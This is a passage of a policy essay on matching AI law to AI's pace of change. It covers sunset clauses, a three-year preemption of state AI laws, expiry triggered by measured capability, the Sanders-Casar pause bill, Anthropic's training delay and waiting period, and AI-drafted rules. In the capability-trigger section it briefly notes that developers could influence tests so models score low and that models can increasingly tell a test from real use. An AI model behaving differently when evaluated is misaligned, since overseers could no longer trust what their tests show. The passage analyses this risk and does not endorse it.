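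The first lapse may have done less damage than feared. The security chief of a health-sector group that shares cybersecurity information told Infosecurity Magazine, in *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*, that it had almost no effect on the rate of sharing. One industry's experience over six weeks is thin evidence, though, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the law soon. They would worry more about a lapse that looked permanent.

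The Defense Production Act has had a sunset clause since 1950. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals. The clause worked as intended in 1953, when Congress let four of the Act's seven original titles expire, including the powers to seize property and control wages and prices. But the Act has also lapsed by accident, from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. During the second lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not award new contracts with priority over a supplier's other customers.

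Congress appears to have renewed the Act again before its expiry on 30 September 2026, but only until 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the text of a stopgap funding bill, gives the new date. The bill passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and became law on 2 September (GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced spending under the Act on 8 October, after the earlier expiry date, which suggests that the extension took effect.

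The Senate text changes only one date in the Defense Production Act, as one item on a list that also covers grain inspection and passport fees. It offered no realistic chance to change the president's powers over AI, even though the power President Biden used to make AI developers report safety tests is among those that expire. The National Taxpayers Union, which opposes that use, had called for Congress to narrow the Act when it came up for renewal and to put a "shot clock on expiry" for new interpretations (National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*). A separate House bill would change the Act's powers and extend it for five years (Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*).

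Both laws now expire on the same day as the government's funding. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes a senator who expects another stopgap funding bill until February or March. If Congress extends both laws in that bill, as it did in September's, it will have moved the Defense Production Act's expiry date four times in about a year.

When laws expire on a funding deadline, members cannot vote against one of the laws up for renewal without risking a shutdown, so a bad law survives. If the funding talks fail, a good law lapses. An AI law should expire in a month with no funding deadline, and members should be guaranteed a debate on that law alone.

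### Three years without state AI laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version. In 2025, two Republican senators briefly agreed to cut the House's ten-year ban on state AI laws to five years, before the Senate removed the ban.

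The formula for growth over T months, 2^(T/d), shows how much AI could change during each ban.

| Length of ban | Growth in horizon if d is 3.6 months | Growth if d is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years (2026 draft) | 1,000-fold | 35-fold |
| 5 years (2025 Senate compromise) | 100,000-fold | 380-fold |
| 10 years (2025 House bill) | 10 billion-fold | 140,000-fold |

The ten-year numbers have no practical meaning, which is a reason not to fix a rule for that long. Three years is easier to check against experience. At the older doubling time, the time horizon would have been about 12 minutes in November 2023. Three years later it had reached 27 hours, about 130 times as long, though on different tasks. A legislator voting for the three-year ban should therefore expect the models at its end to be very different from the ones members had in mind.

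The sunset clause would at least put the burden of winning a new vote where it belongs, on the companies that want to keep the ban. If Congress deadlocked again, the ban would end and states would recover their authority. That makes a three-year ban much easier to defend than a permanent one, particularly if the federal safety duties continued after it ended.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, objected that the draft would turn the current floor on state AI laws into a "federal ceiling" and called preemption a "generational mistake". Preemption would also interfere with learning, which is supposed to be the main advantage of a temporary law. California, New York and Illinois have different laws, and comparing their results is the closest thing the United States has to Ranchordás's experiments. Preemption would stop new state experiments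 while Congress was meant to be gathering evidence for its next decision.

A three-year ban could also last longer in practice. If the draft had become law in July 2026, the ban would have ended in July 2029, shortly after the Texas legislature finished its regular session and about 18 months before the next one. States could shorten this gap by passing laws in advance that take effect when the ban ends.

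Congress has used a temporary ban like this before. In October 1998 it barred states for three years from putting new taxes on internet access, to allow time to study a new technology. It extended the ban repeatedly, sometimes after a short lapse, and made it permanent in February 2016 as part of a law on customs enforcement. Taxes on internet access are unpopular, so the ban had more public support than the AI moratorium that the Senate rejected almost unanimously. But a ban on state AI laws could survive in the same way if its supporters attached it to a bill that had to pass.

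### Expiry tied to capability

A law could instead expire, or return to the legislature for review, when AI reaches a measured level. If legislators wanted a review each time the time horizon had grown by a factor of G, the interval between reviews would be

T = d × log₂(G)

Tenfold growth takes about 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and about 23 months if it doubles every seven. A review fixed every two years would suit the slower pace, but at the faster pace it would come after 100-fold growth. A capability trigger would adjust automatically and avoid needless reviews if progress stopped.

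Governments already use such triggers where they have a trusted measure. Since 1970, a joint federal and state programme has paid extra weeks of unemployment benefit when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level, without a new vote each time. AI has no measure as dependable as the unemployment rate. METR's margin of error for one model in March 2026 was wider than the tenfold growth that would trigger the review. A horizon measured on software tasks might also miss a sudden advance in biology.

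A developer that benefited from preemption would have a reason to influence the test so that its models scored below the trigger, and models are increasingly able to distinguish a test from real use. The law would also need to cover models that companies use internally. Otherwise, the trigger would take effect months after the capability existed.

The trigger's effect should depend on the law. Preemption could end automatically, which would free states to respond to a kind of AI that Congress had not considered. For safety duties, the trigger should start a review but leave the duties in force until Congress replaces them. If they ended automatically, developers would be released from them just as their models became more capable.

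METR has the most experience with this measurement, but it is a private organisation that needs companies' cooperation, and giving it the power to end a federal law would invite a constitutional challenge. A government official could instead make the formal finding using METR's data. Since *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court has accepted that Congress can make a law's operation depend on a fact the executive determines. The Commerce Department's testing center is the obvious candidate to make the finding, although a Commerce Secretary who liked the existing rules could delay it.

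The Government Accountability Office is more independent of the president, but *Bowsher v. Synar* limits what Congress can do with its results. The law in that case let the office's head determine automatic spending cuts, and letting the office determine when an AI law expires would be uncomfortably close to that. Congress could still use the office's measurements to start its own review, because each chamber controls its own procedure. A sensible preemption clause would let the Commerce Department end the ban early if it found tenfold growth, require a congressional debate if the Government Accountability Office found this first, and end the ban after two years at the latest, in case neither measured anything.

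## Should AI be slowed down, or government sped up?

Governments can narrow the gap between AI and democratic institutions by slowing AI development or by making law faster. One less common proposal would let AI systems represent citizens when there is no time to ask them, and another would keep democratic procedure slow on purpose. Slowing AI and speeding up law work well together, and probably neither is enough alone. In one model, the mandatory waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive now recommends would postpone superintelligence by about four months, while the average significant federal rule in GAO's study took about four years.

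### A pause by law

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would immediately pause the development of AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

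*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Anyone who tried to get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty".

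That definition is too loose for a criminal law. Public models already match skilled people at a wide range of programming and mathematical tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that the Act bans products with more than a billion users. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs. A narrower definition, such as AI that outperforms the best experts in nearly every field, would fit that intention better.

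A legal pause would change who loses from delay. Companies now keep training models while Congress debates. Under the Act they would have to wait, so they would want the department to finish its rules, much as companies that needed landfills wanted the EPA to finish its rules under the statutory defaults of 1984. Legislators would also vote while the models they had debated were still current.

The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, but the declaration has no legal effect. He plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*),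 but it would still need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage, which says the delay runs from November to January and is meant to improve protection of the model's weights and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

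The delay will do little to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers this estimate probably slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the company can start the run in January with better methods and recover most of the lost time. The delay could still be worthwhile if it stops someone from stealing the weights, since nobody can recall a stolen copy.

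Amodei also announced an experiment that may matter more, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays aren't longer because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

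In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" to make AI safer and give the public time to deliberate. If the model is right, his proposal would add about four months. That is slightly longer than the time horizon takes to double at METR's latest rate, and about as long as Congress took to pass the Take It Down Act on its second attempt, when almost nobody opposed it.

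### Who decides when a slowdown ends

The Sanders-Casar bill gives much of this decision to the president, who would choose the new department's leaders. Trump could end the pause early by staffing the department quickly and having it publish weak rules. A president who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts empty.

Sanders chose differently in a March 2026 bill that would place a moratorium on AI data centres. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* reports that the moratorium would last until Congress passed a law expressly ending it. Forty-one senators could keep it in place for years by blocking that law.

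| Slowdown | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar pause | The new department is staffed and has set rules | The president and the department's leaders |
| Data centre moratorium | A law that expressly ends it | Congress and the president |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic is satisfied with security and alignment | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | 60 to 90 days pass | A government agency, which could extend it |

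A waiting period ends automatically, so a deadlocked Congress cannot turn it into a permanent ban, but it also ends even if no one has used the time well.

### Foreign competition and enforcement

Trump objects to slowing down on the grounds that the United States is in a race. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", he said in September, according to Roll Call. Amodei shares some of this worry, and calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable" partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a four-month delay would erase between a third and two-thirds of that lead, and a year's pause could erase all of it. But they might slow down too, because some of them improve their models by training on answers from American ones.

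Lifland accepts that the lead is short but draws the opposite conclusion. The AI Futures Project thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so no American lead is long enough and the two countries need an agreement. The group proposes that the United States pause AI research first, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. This plan risks part of the lead for an agreement that may never come. But if Lifland is right about how long safety will take, even the full lead would be too short to make superintelligence safe.

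Governments also lack tools to check that everyone has slowed down. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

A pause on large training runs is the easiest kind of slowdown to enforce. A run of 10^25 operations would occupy about 10,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips for roughly a month. Inspectors could find a facility of that size, although a run on newer chips would need fewer of them.

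Checking that a company observes a waiting period is harder, because inspectors have to know what its researchers are doing with a model. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company, with nearly the same access as employees. His waiting period would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements. In its estimates for a 60-to-90-day wait, the AI Futures Project assumes that the wait covers every one of these improvements.

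### The antitrust suit

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break the law. On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace, and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies in California. They argue that the rivals made an illegal agreement that reduces the value of a subscription (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI answered that the companies did not need to wait for one.

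Public statements of support do not prove that the companies made a deal, and courts usually look for evidence beyond similar behavior by rivals. The suit could still discourage companies from discussing details, such as how long each would wait.

The plaintiffs also have a good democratic argument. Their lawyer objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements", but the plaintiffs don't mind companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. If the companies set the pace of AI development together, voters could not remove the people who chose it. A statute that made every developer wait would solve both the democratic problem and the antitrust problem, because elected legislators would set the pace and a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors.

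### Law that acts faster

Karen Kornbluh wants Congress to write AI companies' main duties into law, instead of relying on regulators whom the president can dismiss. Before releasing a model, a company would have to prove to independent testers that the model met safety standards, as drug companies do for their products. Technical and national security experts would write those standards by a deadline, and defaults set in the law would apply if they missed it. Citizens and state attorneys general could enforce the rules, and developers would be liable for harm.

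Parts of this programme are already in bills. Kornbluh points to one from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs that would have government-assigned testers check a model before its release or broad internal use. Covering internal use is important because a company can use a model for research long before the public sees it.

The timetable depends most on who bears the burden of proof. When a regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, the model stays on the market while the regulator gathers evidence. Requiring the company to prove that the model is safe keeps it off the market in the meantime, so the company no longer gains from delay, even though the regulator works no faster.

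Kornbluh's programme would therefore slow AI as well, perhaps by a lot. The Food and Drug Administration aims to finish reviewing an ordinary new drug about ten months after accepting the application. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon would grow nearly sevenfold in ten months, so if AI testers took that long, developers would have far better models in their laboratories before each tested model was released. To avoid such a delay, testers would need to finish in weeks.

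Detailed statutes also become outdated, as the Delaney Clause did. Kornbluh's list mostly avoids this problem, because duties to report incidents, keep a working off switch and know who is using a model do not depend on current techniques. Political opposition is the more serious obstacle, since Congress has to pass the programme and Trump has to sign it. Kornbluh also looks to the states, which could adopt several parts without him.

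A liability case that goes to trial takes nearly three years, but the prospect of paying damages can make a company careful in advance. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even when they have complied with AI safety law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but thinks liability is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

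### AI that drafts rules and reads comments

Governments are also using AI to speed up their own work. In 2025 British officials used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking it. In an earlier trial, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, officials corrected the tool's list of themes before it sorted the responses. The government reported that the tool's results were nearly identical to those of its own staff.

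American plans go further. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini and have them ready for White House review within 30 days of the initial idea. The department's top lawyer told staff that rules only had to be "good enough". In 2025, according to The Washington Post, a tool built by Elon Musk's cost-cutting team helped the housing department decide in less than two weeks which of 1,083 sections of its regulations to keep. An employee said the tool had misread some of the law. One person checking its work full time for two weeks would have had about four and a half minutes per section.

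A faster draft also saves less time than it seems to. The fixed steps of a major rule still take about nine months.

Accountability first requires officials to explain what they approve, and they cannot explain text they have not read. The problem gets worse when AI also writes the public comments. In 2025 a Southern California air-quality agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing limits on gas appliances through an AI-assisted campaign service. When staff contacted a few of the supposed authors, some said they had not written anything. If an agency had used AI to sort those comments and draft its reply, the exchange might have involved no people on either side.

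Officials can catch some mistakes by reading a random sample of comments. If the tool mishandles 5% of comments, an official who reads 59 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95). Sampling would probably miss a single comment from an engineer who had noticed a fatal flaw in the rule, so officials should also read any comment that the tool marks as unusual.

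Legislators have started to use AI as well. In September 2025 the US House announced it would give staff access to Microsoft's Copilot. Members often vote on long bills they have not read, so an AI summary could be an improvement. But a member who asks a company's model to assess a bill regulating that company should at least compare the answer with a competitor's, and preferably with a human adviser's.

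Enow's *The 30-Day problem* describes a January 2026 Pentagon directive to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. METR's observations of one Anthropic model took 47 days to become public that autumn, so an official on the Pentagon's timetable could easily have to decide whether to deploy a model before independent evidence was available.

### AI systems that represent citizens

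*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades while technology changes rapidly. It proposes that AI systems and institutions work from "thick models of value", which record what people care about and why. An AI system could then apply those values to a situation nobody had foreseen, and people could trace its decision back to something they had endorsed.

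The simplest alternative would be to predict what citizens want from their past choices. Edelman and colleagues reject this because choices reflect habit, addiction and social pressure as well as values. Someone who puts work before family may be ambitious or may be afraid of losing a job, and their choices look the same either way. They also argue that extrapolating past preferences lacks accountability, because a prediction that 58% of citizens would accept a policy contains no reasons that anyone could dispute.

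Suppose a power shortage begins at two in the morning, and AI agents for households, a hospital and a data centre have ten minutes to share the remaining power. An agent that had studied only past use would know that one household always runs its heating overnight, but one with a thick model would know that the heating is for an elderly parent and that the family would give up almost anything else first. It could negotiate on that basis and explain its reasons in the morning.

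For the agent to be accountable, it must give reasons, and someone must be able to question, overrule and replace it. Whoever builds the model of people's values also greatly influences the result. People whose agent misrepresents them would need a right to correct or dismiss it, much as losing voters get another election. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal is mostly theoretical.

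AI representatives might be acceptable for urgent, minor and reversible decisions, such as how to share electricity for a night, if each decision lapsed within days unless an elected body confirmed it. Deciding whether a company may publish a powerful model's weights does not qualify, because nobody could take the weights back once they were published.

### Slow on purpose

In the Carnegie Endowment essay *Solidarity, Not Speed, for AI Governance*, Poggiali (2025) argues that people use speed to avoid accountability and concentrate power, and that democrats should respond with "strategic slowness", which leaves time to consult people and include them. In April 2025, for example, Brazil's government and an American company launched a digital wallet that lets people sell their personal data. Brazil's Congress was also considering a bill that would treat data as something to sell rather than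 protect. Whether to allow such sales is worth deciding slowly, because Brazilians would find it hard to recover their privacy after companies had bought their data.

Poggiali's other example, the consortium that sets standards for the World Wide Web, is less convincing for frontier AI. Companies, officials and engineers created it through deliberation, but browser makers needed common standards for their products to work, whereas an AI developer that waits for its rivals may lose customers.

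Enow adds that following procedure builds trust, and that democratic allies share technology and data because they trust each other's systems of government. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, which cut off the British institute testing them, partly supports this. Allies who lose access without warning have a reason to depend less on American AI. Enow also credits the EU's long deliberations with addressing bias and transparency, but the EU has since postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk rules, so Europeans are still waiting for much of that benefit.

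The main weakness of deliberate slowness is that it restrains only people who follow the procedure. In June, the Commerce Secretary restricted Anthropic's models without waiting for Congress. Poggiali could reply that Congress should limit what a secretary can do alone, for example by making such orders expire unless it votes to keep them. That is a good reply for government decisions, but such a limit would not stop a company from training its next model while hearings continue.

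Slow procedure costs less where organisations also adopt AI slowly, as in many public services.

### What fits together

How much slower AI would have to become depends on the procedure. To keep the time horizon from growing by more than a factor of G while a procedure takes T months, the doubling time must be at least

d = T / log₂(G)

If legislators could tolerate fourfold growth, an arbitrary but fairly generous limit, d would have to be half of T.

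| Procedure | Time taken | Doubling time needed | Slowdown from 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, second attempt | 4 months | 2 months | None |
| Fixed steps of a major federal rule | 9 months | 4.5 months | 1.25 times |
| One full Congress | 24 months | 12 months | 3.3 times |
| Average significant rule in GAO's study | 48 months | 24 months | 6.7 times |

Amodei's waiting period would slow AI by much less than a factor of three. But if AI returned to its older doubling time of seven months, institutions would have 14 months before fourfold growth, instead of about seven. An agency with narrow instructions and a firm deadline could finish a rule in 14 months. The more AI slows down, the less law has to speed up, and vice versa. Kornbluh includes the Sanders-Casar bill among the proposals for faster law.

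Deliberate slowness depends on a slowdown in AI development more than any other position does, because long consultations are useful only if the models under discussion are still in use when the consultations end. It is compatible with using AI to sort comments, if officials spend the time they save on hearing more people. It conflicts with 30-day drafting, and even more with AI representatives, which are meant to make decisions without consulting anyone.

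Sanders and Amodei both want AI to slow down, but Sanders would never allow superintelligence, while Amodei thinks companies can build powerful AI safely if they take enough time. They could both support a law that imposed a temporary limit and left the question of a permanent ban to a later vote.
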